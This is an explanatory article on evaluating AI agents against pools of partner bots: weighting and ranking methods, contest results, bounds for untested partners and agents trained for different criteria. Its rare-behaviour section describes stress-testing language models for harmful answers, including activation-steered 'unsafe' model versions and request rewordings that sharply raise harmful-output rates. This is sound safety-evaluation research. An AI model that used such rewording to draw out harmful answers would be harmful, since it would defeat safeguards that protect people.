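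Adding a copy of a partner to the pool affects only the scoring rules that use weights. A duplicate exploiter doesn't change any agent's worst-case score or largest regret, but it makes exploiters a larger share of the pool, so it can change averages, percentile scores and tail means.

Duplicates can change a ranking, and they can be hard to spot. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which three agents average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. Adding a slight variation on the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking. The paper also points out that it is hard to tell from the parameters of two neural networks whether they behave differently. Comparing scores can help, but it can also mislead. Agent B scores 40 with every partner, so a tester who had tried only B would think all four partners were copies of one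 another.

Removing duplicates isn't always right either. If the tester drew the six partners at random from the market where the agent will work, three exploiters out of six would suggest that exploiters are common, and dropping two would discard that evidence. Equal weights make sense for such a random sample, but most pools contain whichever bots the designers thought of or found easy to build.

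### Observed frequencies

A firm with records of past deals can weight each type of partner by how often it turned up. This assumes that future partners will resemble past ones, which may not be true if releasing the agent changes who turns up.

Even without such a change, a short record may not be enough to choose between agents. Agents A and C tie when exploiters make up about 32% of partners and the other three types are equally common. If 10 of 40 recorded partners were exploiters, a 95% confidence interval for their true share runs from about 14% to 40%, so either agent could be the better choice. If 100 of 400 were exploiters, the interval narrows to between 21% and 30%, and Agent A is the better choice across that whole range.

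The counts also depend on which agent the firm was using at the time. Exploiters reveal themselves by taking advantage of trust. An agent as guarded as B gives them no chance to do that, so the firm may have recorded them as hard bargainers.

Outsiders can also distort the frequencies. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discusses Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models on prompts its users submit. These users may not represent everyone who relies on the models. Anyone can also submit any prompt any number of times, so someone could raise a model's score by sending many prompts of a kind it handles well. A bargaining market with free accounts would have the same weakness.

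### Weights calculated from the results

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* so that duplicates would no longer matter. Applied to agents and partners, it works like this:

1. Put the scores in a table with one row per agent and one column per partner.
2. Imagine a game between two players who choose at the same time. One picks a distribution over the agents and wants a high average score, while the other picks a distribution over the partners and wants a low one.
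3. Find a *Nash equilibrium* of this game, meaning a pair of distributions such that neither player can do better by changing only their own.
4. If there are several equilibria, take the one with the highest *entropy*, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible.
5. Use the equilibrium distribution over partners as the weights. An agent's average score under them is its *Nash average*.

The method also works when agents play one another. The rows and columns are then the same agents, and the entries are the log-odds of winning. Suppose there are three agents, and the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 90% of the time. The equilibrium gives each agent a weight of ⅓. If someone adds a copy of the third agent, the two copies get ⅙ each and the others keep their ⅓, so all the agents still have equal Nash averages.

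Elo ratings, which come from chess, don't have this property. The difference between two agents' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. In this example, all three ratings start at 0. Adding the copy raises the second agent's rating to 63 and lowers the first agent's to −63, because the first agent now faces two opponents that usually beat it. Researchers still test ranking methods with clones. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) adds eight clones to a set of eight agents and measures how accurately each method ranks the original eight.

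Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games. The human tied with the best agents, and the researchers concluded that the reported superhuman averages came partly from a selection of games that suited the agents.

However, an adversary sets the weights, favoring partners that hold down the scores of even the best agents. In the running table, Agent B guarantees 40, and no agent can score more than 40 with the exploiter. The adversary can therefore put all the weight on the exploiter, which gives Nash averages of 0, 40 and 25. These equal the worst-case scores and rank B first.

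Other equilibria exist because B scores 40 with every partner. The adversary can move some weight to the other partners without loss, as long as A and C still average no more than 40. The equilibrium with the highest entropy puts about 55% of the weight on the exploiter, which makes the Nash averages 31.3 for A and 40 for both B and C.

The tie between B and C is fragile. If B scored 41 instead of 40 with each of the other three partners, the adversary would have to put all the weight on the exploiter, and C's Nash average would fall from 40 to 25. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that equilibria can jump like this after small changes in the data. Copies can still have a small effect when there are several equilibria. With three exploiters in the pool, the highest-entropy equilibrium gives them 58% of the weight in total, and A's Nash average drops from 31.3 to 30.3.

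Adding an easy partner does little harm under Nash averaging because the adversary gives it no weight, but adding an impossible one does a lot of harm. If the stonewaller joins the pool, it takes all the weight and every agent's Nash average is 0. The tester can avoid this by filling the table with regrets instead of scores. The stonewaller then gets no weight, and the highest-entropy equilibrium splits the weight equally between the cooperative partner and the exploiter. The average regrets under these weights are 20 for A, 25 for B and 15 for C. So Nash averaging favours B, the maximin choice, when the table contains scores, and C, the minimax-regret choice, when it contains regrets. The weights don't measure how often the agent will meet each partner in either case.

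Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is adversarial. It also prevents testers from choosing the weights themselves, though they may have good reasons to prefer different ones.

Treating every partner as an adversary misdescribes cooperative partners, who gain when the agent does. The *deviation ratings* of Marris and colleagues use each player's own payoffs and allow any number of players. They start from a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint distribution over everyone's choices such that no player would gain by committing to one fixed choice beforehand. A strategy's rating is the expected change in its player's payoff from switching to it, so no rating is above 0. The method finds the equilibrium that makes the largest of these changes as low as possible, fixes the ratings that cannot go any lower, and repeats this for the rest.

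Deviation ratings don't change when copies are added. They also don't change when a constant is added to every agent's score with a given partner, so the tester can enter either the agents' scores or their negated regrets and get the same ratings. But the tester also needs the partners' payoffs, which the running table leaves out.

Noise in test results also affects the weights calculated from them. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, studied this effect in α-Rank, a method that rates strategies by how much time an evolving population would spend on each. In a simulated football tournament with ten agents, greater uncertainty about the match results made the agents' ranking weights more uncertain. They also proved that the number of matches sufficient for a reliable ranking grows with the inverse square of the smallest difference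 the ranking depends on, so halving that difference quadruples that number.

### A set of plausible weightings

A tester who can't defend a single weighting may still be able to rule some out. Let Γ be the set of weightings that remain plausible. The *Gamma-minimax* rule, stated for scores, gives each agent its lowest average over the set,

*U*(π, Γ) = the minimum of *U*(π, β) over all weightings β in Γ,

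and picks the agent for which this is highest. Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good discussed the idea in the early 1950s, soon after Wald's work on minimax. If Γ contains a single weighting, the rule is the ordinary average, and if Γ contains every possible weighting, it is the maximin rule.

Suppose the tester is confident that exploiters make up between 10% and 40% of partners and takes the other three types to be equally common. Over this range, Agent A's average falls from 66 to 44 and C's from 58 to 47, while B's stays at 40. The lowest averages are 44, 40 and 47, so the rule picks C. If the range ended at 30% it would pick A, and if it ended at 70% it would pick B. (The average changes linearly with the weights, so the tester only has to check the ends of the range, or the corners of the set if several weights are uncertain.)

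The lower end of the range has no effect on this choice, because neither A nor C ever scores higher when there are more exploiters. A tester who believes the share is between 0% and 40% gets the same answer as one who is sure it is between 39% and 40%, which seems wrong. C scores 8 points lower than A with a 10% share and only 3 points higher with a 40% share. A tester who cares about this difference can apply minimax regret to the set, comparing each agent with the best candidate under each weighting. Between 10% and 40%, A is never more than 3 points behind the best candidate, while C can be 8 behind and B 26, so minimax regret picks A.

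A simpler compromise mixes the average with the worst case:

(1 − *e*) × average score + *e* × worst-case score,

where *e* is between 0 and 1. Starting from equal weights, the mixture gives Agent A 55 − 55*e*, B 40, and C 52.5 − 27.5*e*. The choice moves from A to C when *e* is about 9%, and from C to B when it is about 45%.

The mixture is also a case of Gamma-minimax. It gives an agent's lowest average if the tester's weights are right for a share 1 − *e* of partners and the remaining share *e* could be any mix of partners from the pool. At the two switching points, exploiters make up 32% and 59% of partners in the least favourable case, the same as the break-even shares calculated earlier. The shares match because the exploiter is the worst partner for both A and C, and B does equally well with everyone.

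This reading gives the tester a way to choose *e*. If 15 of the last 100 partners fitted none of the four types, the tester might set *e* to 15%, which selects C. But this assumes that the unfamiliar partners are no worse for the agent than the exploiter.

The mixture still depends on the pool because it includes the average. With three exploiters in the pool, C is already first when *e* is 0, and B overtakes it when *e* reaches only 18%. If the stonewaller joins the original pool, every agent's worst-case score is 0, so the worst-case term gives the tester no protection and the mixture ranks the agents by their averages for any *e* below 1.

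### Fewer partners under uncertain weights

A tester with many versions of an agent may not be able to test each one with a large pool of partners, especially if some of the partners are people. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) presents RPOSST, a method for choosing a few partners and their weights to reproduce the results of the full test as closely as possible.

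In the running table, two partners are enough to reproduce the three agents' averages over all four. With weights of 78.6% on the hard bargainer and 21.4% on the exploiter, the agents average 55, 40 and 52.5. But these weights are right only if the four partner types are equally common. If exploiters make up half of all partners and the other three types are equally common, the true averages are 36.7, 40 and 43.3, so the two-partner test overrates A by 18.3 points and C by 9.2.

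RPOSST looks for a short test that stays accurate in both situations:

1. The tester runs a small number of existing agents, called *tuning policies*, with every partner in the pool.
2. The tester lists the weightings that might turn out to be appropriate, and gives a probability to each combination of a tuning policy and a weighting.
3. For each short test it considers, the method draws *N* of these combinations at random. In each one, it compares the policy's score on the short test with its score on the full test under that weighting.
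4. It averages the *k* largest errors.
5. It adjusts the short test's weights to reduce this average, and repeats the process from step 3. At the end, it keeps the set of partners with the smallest errors.

Morrill and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player designs the short test and an opponent picks the *k* combinations where it is least accurate. The measure in step 4, called *k-of-N*, had already been used for other problems. When *k* = *N*, it is the expected error over all combinations, and when *k* = 1 and *N* is large, it is close to the largest error. If *N* grows while *k*/*N* stays the same, the measure approaches a tail mean of the errors. In the example, three agents and two weightings give six combinations, with errors of 18.3, 9.2 and four zeros. The errors average 4.6 over all six and 13.8 over the worst two.

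The tester can minimize the largest error by lowering the hard bargainer's weight to 65.5%. The agents then score 45.8, 40 and 47.9, and no score is off by more than 9.2 points. No single score for A could have a smaller maximum error, because A's two true averages are 18.3 points apart. However, the short test now ranks C first even if the four types are equally common, in which case A should win. The tester can avoid this by keeping the scores with the two partners separate and weighting them once there is better evidence. For these three agents, every share of exploiters has a weight that reproduces the true averages, as long as the other three types are equally common.

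The short test may misjudge future agents. Agent D, from the discussion of regret, scores 100 with the erratic partner and 0 with the others. Its average over all four partners is 25, but the short test would give it 0. RPOSST's guarantee extends to future agents only if they behave like mixtures of the tuning policies, so Morrill and colleagues recommend making the tuning policies as varied as possible.

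They tested the method on a simple overtaking game, on results from two computer poker competitions, and on one-on-one races in the video game Gran Turismo 7. In each case, they hid the results of some policies, built tests of one to three opponents from the rest, and checked how accurately these tests scored the hidden policies. They used four target weightings, ranging from equal weights to ones that emphasised difficult opponents, and set *k*/*N* to 1%.

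RPOSST was about as accurate as the best simpler method, or better. Its advantage was clearest in the 2017 poker competition, for the policies hardest to score. Simpler methods that minimised the largest error also tended to do better than one that minimised the average error. Allowing for different policies usually mattered more than allowing for different weightings, although this may be due to the four weightings chosen.

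In the races, RPOSST reduced 46 opponents to two, and chose the same two in 90 of 100 trials. One was a strong driver that other policies beat about half the time. The other was weaker, so losing to it identified the worst policies. Testing against these two opponents picked out the same three leading policies as testing against the full set. But when Morrill and colleagues also penalised collisions, every method became less accurate, and RPOSST was no longer clearly better than the others.

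### A designed population: the Concordia Contest

Contest organisers often have no partner distribution to copy, so they design one. In the Concordia Contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, language-model agents took part in text-based social simulations. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams submitted final agents, all running on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, to compare agent designs rather than team budgets.

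The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played social dilemmas on a reality show. The contest kept Melting Pot's two modes. Resident mode tests whether copies of the agent keep cooperating with each other when a few others behave differently, and visitor mode tests whether the agent can fit in with others' conventions.

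The organisers designed all five situations to be *cooperation-eliciting*, meaning that an agent does well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. Most of the background characters were inclined to cooperate, but some final scenarios included characters who weren't. The organisers then ranked the agents by Elo, and the top five played against one another and a baseline called the rational agent.

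| Agent | Elo in first phase | Rank | Elo in cross-play | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 | 1 | 1433 | 6 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 2 | 1538 | 2 |
| Super agent | 1566 | 3 | 1476 | 4 |
| Cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 1561 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 5 | 1533 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 16 | 1459 | 5 |

The leader of the first phase finished last in cross-play, and the fourth-placed agent won. The change of partners may explain this, but the first-phase differences were small. Megamind's 24-point Elo lead over Cgcal predicts winning only about 53% of the time. Smith and colleagues caution that Elo can be unstable when agents are this close.

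They also recalculated the rankings with three voting methods, which treat the agents as candidates in an election. All three ranked Cgcal first in the cross-play, but they put Megamind fourth instead of last. In the first phase, Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head, put Cgcal joint second. Ranked Pairs, which in ordinary elections keeps the same winner when clones enter, put it eighth. If the organisers had used Ranked Pairs to choose five finalists, they would have left out Cgcal, the eventual winner.

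Few agents did well. Across the first-phase scenarios, the average agent scored 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible and 1 is the highest, and only five agents did significantly better than the baseline. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the development phase, so the agents may have learned the practice scenarios too well.

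The final phase had only 14 scenarios, all in text. Their mix reflects the organisers' interest in cooperation and wasn't chosen to match how often an agent will meet people who want to cheat it. An agent like A, which does best with cooperative partners, could rank highly on such a mix, and a firm whose customers deal with many exploiters would have to weight the results differently. The cross-play doesn't show how common exploiters are either, because the partners were the finalists themselves, who had qualified through a test that mostly rewarded cooperation.

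## From tested partners to untested ones

Every score discussed so far describes only the partners in the pool. Agent B's worst-case score of 40 means that it scored at least 40 with each of the four partners, but it might score lower with a fifth. To conclude anything about the fifth, a tester has to assume some connection between it and the other four. If the fifth behaves almost exactly like one of them, the tester can draw conclusions about the worst case and regret. Conclusions about averages and percentiles are possible if the tester picked all the partners at random from the population the agent will meet.

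### Partners who behave like tested ones

Villin and colleagues prove a bound for partners who resemble tested ones. To measure how far apart two partners are, take one situation in the game, find the difference between their probabilities of choosing each action, and add up these differences, ignoring signs. The distance between the partners is the largest such total in any situation. Now suppose that every real partner is within a distance *e* of some tested partner, that the game lasts *T* steps, and that no reward in a single step is larger than *r*. Then, for any agent,

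- its score with a real partner differs from its score with the nearby tested partner by less than *e* × *T*² × *r* / 2, and
- its regret differs by less than twice that amount.

*T* is squared because a different action can affect the reward for that step and, by changing the course of the game, every later reward. The bound on regret is twice as large because both the agent's score and the best achievable score can change. An agent's worst-case score over all real partners can therefore be lower than its worst-case score in the pool, but by no more than the bound on score.

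Villin and colleagues test their methods on a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 4 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. They set *e* to 0.5, which here means that two partners' chances of cooperating differ by less than 25 percentage points in any situation. The bounds are then 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2 = 11.25 for the score and 22.5 for regret. Total scores can only range from 0 to 15, so the regret bound is always met, and the score bound gives a useful minimum only if the agent scores more than 11.25 with the tested partner.

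The published proof also treats the last round incorrectly, and its steps actually add up to *e* × *T*(*T* + 1) × *r* / 2, or 15. In this game 11.25 still holds because no reward is negative, and a more careful calculation lowers it to about 6.3. If two partners at this distance have acted alike so far, we can match up their random choices so that they act alike in the next round at least 75% of the time. The agent can then lose at most 15 points if they first differ in round one, 10 in round two and 5 in round three. This gives 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 0.25 × 10 + 0.75² × 0.25 × 5 ≈ 6.3, which is still over two fifths of the range.

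In practice the changes were much smaller. Villin and colleagues drew 512 random partners within this distance of their nine training partners. The agent trained for minimax regret had a largest regret of 3.79 with the training partners and 4.35 with the new ones. But random neighbours are unlikely to include the most harmful one, so this doesn't show how bad a nearby partner could be. The agent trained for the worst case scored at least 3 with both groups. An agent can guarantee itself 3 points with any partner, tested or not, by always defecting, because the payoff for defecting is at least 1 in every round.

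The bound quickly becomes harder to use as games get longer. To keep it within a tenth of the largest possible total reward, *e* can be at most 0.2/*T*, which is about 0.07 for three rounds and 0.0002 for 1,000 steps. Covering all possible partners is also impractical. A partner in the three-round game can face 21 situations (one before the first round, four before the second and 16 before the third). To come within 0.5 of every possible partner, a pool would need one partner for every combination of three cooperation levels across those situations, which is 3²¹, or about ten billion partners.

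A tester needs to cover only the partners an agent will really meet, but usually can't tell how close they are to the tested ones. A bot that copies a tested partner except for one trap can be at the maximum distance of 2 from it. Two customers who word the same request differently can also be 2 apart, if the game counts each sentence as a separate action.

An agent's average with real partners can differ greatly from its tested average, even if every real partner closely resembles a tested one. Suppose every real partner resembles one of the four tested partners in the running table so closely that scores change by at most 1 point. Agent B then never scores below 39, and Agent C's largest regret is at most 17. But Agent A's average could be anything from 0 to 91, because the real partners might all resemble the exploiter or all resemble the cooperative partner. Testers can predict the average,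 percentile score or tail mean only if they also know what share of real partners resembles each tested one.

### Partners picked at random

Suppose instead that the tester draws *n* partners independently from the population the agent will meet, and the agent fails with none of them. If the agent would fail with a share *p* of the population, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure share is no higher than about 3/*n*. This limit is about 1% with 300 partners and about 0.1% with 3,000.

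A similar result doesn't require the tester to define failure. If the tester draws one more partner at random, each of the *n* + 1 partners is equally likely to be the one with whom the agent scores lowest. The chance that the new partner is worse than all the others is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), or less if scores can tie. After four random partners, it is at most 20%. With *m* new partners, the chance that at least one is worse than every tested partner is at most *m*/(*n* + *m*). An agent tested with 100 partners and released to 10,000 could have a 99% chance of meeting someone worse than anyone in the test, and these results don't show how much worse.

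Rare failures become likely when an agent has many encounters. If an agent fails with 0.1% of partners, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 encounters is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A test with 1,000 random partners therefore has about a 37% chance of missing the problem.

When partners are chosen at random, an agent's lowest score is therefore evidence about a percentile of the population. After testing an agent with 300 random partners, the tester can be 95% confident that the agent would score below its lowest result with no more than about 1% of the population. The average is easier to estimate. If all scores lie between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the average over 1,000 random partners is within 4.3 points of the population average. If scores could fall as low as −550, the margin would grow to 28 points.

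These results fail if the partners aren't independent. A thousand bots built on the same language model may behave alike, and so provide little more evidence than one. The tester also has to settle on the agent before drawing the partners. If a developer repairs every failure and then repeats the test with the same partners, a clean result no longer supports the 3/*n* limit. Even choosing among finished agents weakens the limit. For three candidates tested with the same partners, a limit that holds for all of them with 95% confidence is about 4.1/*n*.

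### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A clean test treats all successes alike, although some may have been close to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this extra information to predict how a language model will behave with far more queries than the tester can try:

1. For each test query, they estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas.
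2. They take the ten queries with the highest *p* and convert each probability to −log(−log *p*).
3. They fit a straight line between these values and the logarithm of the share of queries that are at least as risky.
4. They extend the line to rarer queries. For a deployment with 100,000 queries, they read off the value for a one-in-100,000 query.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Suppose *p* is 10⁻⁶ for a one-in-100 query and 10⁻⁴ for a one-in-1,000 query. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on the fitted line it shrinks by a third of its current size each time the query becomes ten times rarer. The forecast for *p* is then about 0.2% for a one-in-10,000 query and 1.7% for a one-in-100,000 query.

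Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Their extreme-value method was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the converted values, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

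The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller test that sampled full answers and checked them for key information, the method was right 75% of the time about whether any query would have a success rate above 50%.

Estimating *p* by repeated sampling is expensive when the behaviour is very rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and correct for the change:

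estimated *p* = the average of *h*(*x*) × (probability of *x* under the original model) / (probability of *x* under the unsafe version),

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if a judge model considers answer *x* harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as 1/1,000. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

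Angell and colleagues also found that a short test can hide differences between models. They gave several models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave only their single most likely answer, each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

Small changes in wording also mattered. Another model rewrote each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the riskiest rewrite raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who treats two partners as similar because they ask for the same thing could therefore badly misjudge the result.

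Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of these rewrites to predict the probability that the riskiest of a given number of unseen rewrites would exceed various levels of *p*, and their predictions were close. Their task was easier than that of Jones and colleagues, because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the set used for the estimates and a random split puts rewrites of the same request in both sets.

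Both papers study queries, and their methods carry over to partners only under further conditions:

- The tester must draw the partners at random from the population that the agent will meet.
- The pool must be large enough to have a tail. The smallest samples used by Jones and colleagues had 100 queries, whereas many partner pools contain only a few dozen bots.
- The tester needs to know how often the agent fails with each partner, which may take hundreds of episodes per partner. Importance sampling could reduce this number, but it requires access to the agent's internal workings and a simulation of how the partner would reply to unusual messages. The correction also multiplies over turns. If it is either ½ or 2 in each turn, then after ten turns it can be anywhere from 1/1,024 to 1,024, and a few conversations may dominate the estimate.
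- The worst partners must be extreme cases of ordinary ones. No curve fitted to Agent A's results with its other three partners would predict its 0 with the exploiter.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the forecasting method beyond language-model behaviour. It uses a small set of new tasks to forecast an agent's worst result in deployment. To train agents, it splits tasks at random into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment. However, these forecasts cover new tasks rather than new partners, which may also react to the agent.

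### Partners who respond to the release

Sampling and forecasting both assume that the population stays the same after the release, but the release may change it, for example if exploiters hear about Agent A and seek it out. With exploiters at 5% of partners, as in the percentile examples, Agent A averages 75, C 64.3 and B 40. If exploiters grow to half of A's partners and the other types shrink in proportion, A's average falls to 39.5. With the same mix, B would still average 40 and C 45.7, so A would drop from first to last even though no partner behaves differently.

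The worst-case scores and largest regrets stay the same, but the sampling limits no longer apply because the tester drew the partners from the pre-release market. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adjust their queries to the model, but they did not study this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also warns that such shifts, whether deliberate or accidental, can make catastrophic failures much more common.

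A trial release may end too early to reveal the problem. Suppose the number of exploiters doubles every month while the number of other partners stays the same. After one month, Agent A still averages 71.4. After three months it averages 55.6, slightly above the 54.1 that Agent C would average with the same partners. After four months, A's average falls to 42.9, below the 47.4 that C would average.

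The fairest comparison would score each agent with the partners its own release would attract. If exploiters would make up half of A's partners but only 15% of C's, the averages to compare are 39.5 for A and 60.1 for C. The tester can't get these shares from records made before the release, but can include high shares of exploiters among the plausible weightings and keep counting exploiters after the release. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest tracking the highest *p* during a language model's deployment and updating the forecast as queries arrive.

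Individual partners may change too. A hard bargainer who discovers that Agent A gives way under pressure may start to behave like an exploiter, or in some way that nobody tested. The worst-case score and the largest regret may then also get worse. The tester can include partners that learn, but the test has to be long enough for them to learn. Twenty rounds of bargaining may reveal little about what a partner will do after 2,000.

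### The limits of learning to cooperate

An agent might cope with untested partners by learning about them as it plays. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning method can reliably cope with every adaptive partner, even if the partner always forgives mistakes.

In the main example, an agent and a partner each choose one of *N* options in each of infinitely many rounds. The agent earns 1 when the choices match and 0 when they don't. Its regret is the long-run average it would have earned by playing the best single option from the start, minus the long-run average it actually earns.

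Some regret is unavoidable with partners who never forgive. Suppose one partner cooperates only as long as the agent always chooses left, another only as long as it always chooses right, and both stop cooperating permanently after one wrong choice. Either first choice then permanently ends cooperation with one of them. Loftin and Oliehoek exclude such cases by requiring the partner to be *open-ended*, meaning that if the agent commits to one option for good, its long-run average reward is the same whatever happened before.

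Even so, for every learning method they construct an open-ended partner with whom its regret is at least

½ × [(*N* − 2)/*N*]²,

minus an amount that they can make as small as they like. This is 0.32 with ten options and approaches ½ as the number of options grows. With only two options it is 0, so the theorem rules out nothing in that case.

The proof uses a different partner depending on how the agent learns:

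- If the agent eventually settles on one option, the partner chooses at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. From then on it rewards only one option, the one that the agent was least likely to settle on. It matches the agent if the agent chose that option in the previous round, and otherwise keeps choosing at random. The agent will probably have settled on something else and earn 1/*N* per round, never discovering that the rewarded option would have earned 1.
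- If the agent never stops switching, the partner chooses at random after each switch for so long that the agent will almost certainly switch again. It starts to match the agent only if the agent waits longer than that. The agent earns about 1/*N* per round, although it could have earned 1 with any option by sticking to it.

Some agents may settle or keep switching, depending on chance. Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two arguments for these agents, which gives the lower figure in the theorem.

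The theorem also applies to an agent with a frozen policy, because such an agent can still learn within an interaction. When there are many options, no agent has low regret with every open-ended partner, so no test could certify that one does.

However, the theorem requires a game that never ends and a partner whose strategy is designed to defeat this particular agent. Loftin and Oliehoek also leave the partner's own payoff out of the analysis. A partner who also wanted the choices to match would hurt itself by choosing at random for so long. For agents that may or may not settle, the partner may even need a strategy that no computer program could carry out. It is still unknown whether some computable learning method could succeed with all computable open-ended partners.

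But ordinary partners can also require a lot of patience. Earlier guarantees for learning agents assume that the time an agent needs to judge an option doesn't grow much as the game goes on. Loftin and Oliehoek show that this assumption fails when the partner uses *fictitious play*, a simple learning rule that chooses the best reply to the other player's past choices. If the agent has chosen left for 1,000 rounds, it must choose right for more than 1,000 rounds before such a partner switches to right. An agent that gave up after 500 would wrongly conclude that the partner will never choose right.

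Loftin and Oliehoek suggest considering only partners that adapt for a reason. The designer could assume that a partner uses a complicated adaptive strategy only if it expects to do better than with a simpler one, given its beliefs about the agent. Alternatively, the designer could arrange strategies in levels and assume that no partner is above a certain level. The lowest level contains strategies that ignore what the agent does, and each higher level contains best responses to the level below. They leave it to future work to find learning methods that guarantee low regret with such partners.

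## Agents trained for one criterion and scored by the others

A developer can use one scoring rule as the *training objective*, the quantity that training tries to improve, and then score the resulting agent by the other rules too. Villin and colleagues did this with the average, the worst case and the largest regret, producing an average-trained, a maximin-trained and a regret-trained agent. If training worked perfectly, each agent would score best on its own criterion when paired with its training partners.

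### Training the agent and the weights together

To train for the worst case or for regret, Villin and colleagues use *gradient descent-ascent*, which adjusts the agent and the partner weights in turn:

1. Start with a random policy and equal weights on all partners.
2. Calculate the agent's score with every partner and, for regret training, its regret.
3. Shift the weights slightly towards partners with low scores (for maximin) or high regret (for minimax regret).
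4. Change the policy slightly in the direction that raises its average score under the weights.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In step 3, the maximin version subtracts a small multiple of the agent's score with each partner from that partner's weight, then adjusts the weights so that they add up to 1 and none is negative. Suppose Agent A from the running table is partway through training, with a weight of 25% on each partner and a multiplier of 0.001. Its scores of 90, 70, 60 and 0 change the weights to 21.5%, 23.5%, 24.5% and 30.5%, so it will practise more with the exploiter. The regret version adds a multiple of each regret instead. Agent A's regrets of 0, 0, 0 and 40 change the weights to 24% for each of the first three partners and 28% for the exploiter.

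Average score and average regret rank agents the same way, so step 4 is the same for both objectives. They differ only in which partners the agent practises with. The average-trained agent keeps equal weights throughout. Two other baselines never practise with the pool. In *self-play*, the agent plays only with copies of itself, and in *fictitious play*, it plays with its own earlier versions.

### Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

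The first experiment uses the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section. In each round, both players get 4 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets 0. The game is small enough to calculate every score exactly.

The training pool consists of a copy of the agent and nine simple partners. Of the nine, one always cooperates, one always defects and one acts at random. Two play tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last move, and two do the opposite of its last move. In each of these pairs, one partner opens by cooperating and the other by defecting. Of the last two, one cooperates until the agent defects, and the other defects until the agent cooperates. The new pool consists of the agent's copy and 512 random variations on the nine simple partners.

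| | Average, training pool | Lowest | Largest regret | Average, new pool | Lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin-trained | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Regret-trained | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Average-trained | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 0.14 | 10.56 | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
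| Random play | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

Each of the first three agents scores best on the criterion it was trained for when tested with the training pool, as the theory predicts. Self-play and fictitious play do worse than random play on all three criteria in both pools.

The maximin-trained agent defects almost all the time. No agent can earn more than 3 points with the partner who always defects, so training puts more weight on that partner. The agent learns to defect in return and then gets almost no practice responding to cooperation. Villin and colleagues observe that it hasn't learned what to do when a partner cooperates. Under the game's payoffs, an agent that always defected would average 7.6 with this pool, close to the trained agent's 7.69.

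Constant defection has its largest regret when it plays its own copy. The two earn 3 each, whereas two cooperating copies would earn 12 each, so the regret is 9. Two random players average 7.5 each, so random play's regret with its own copy is 4.5. Random play has its largest regret, 5.5, with partners such as one that opens with defection and then does the opposite of the agent's last move. Random play earns 5.5 with this partner, and constant defection would earn 11.

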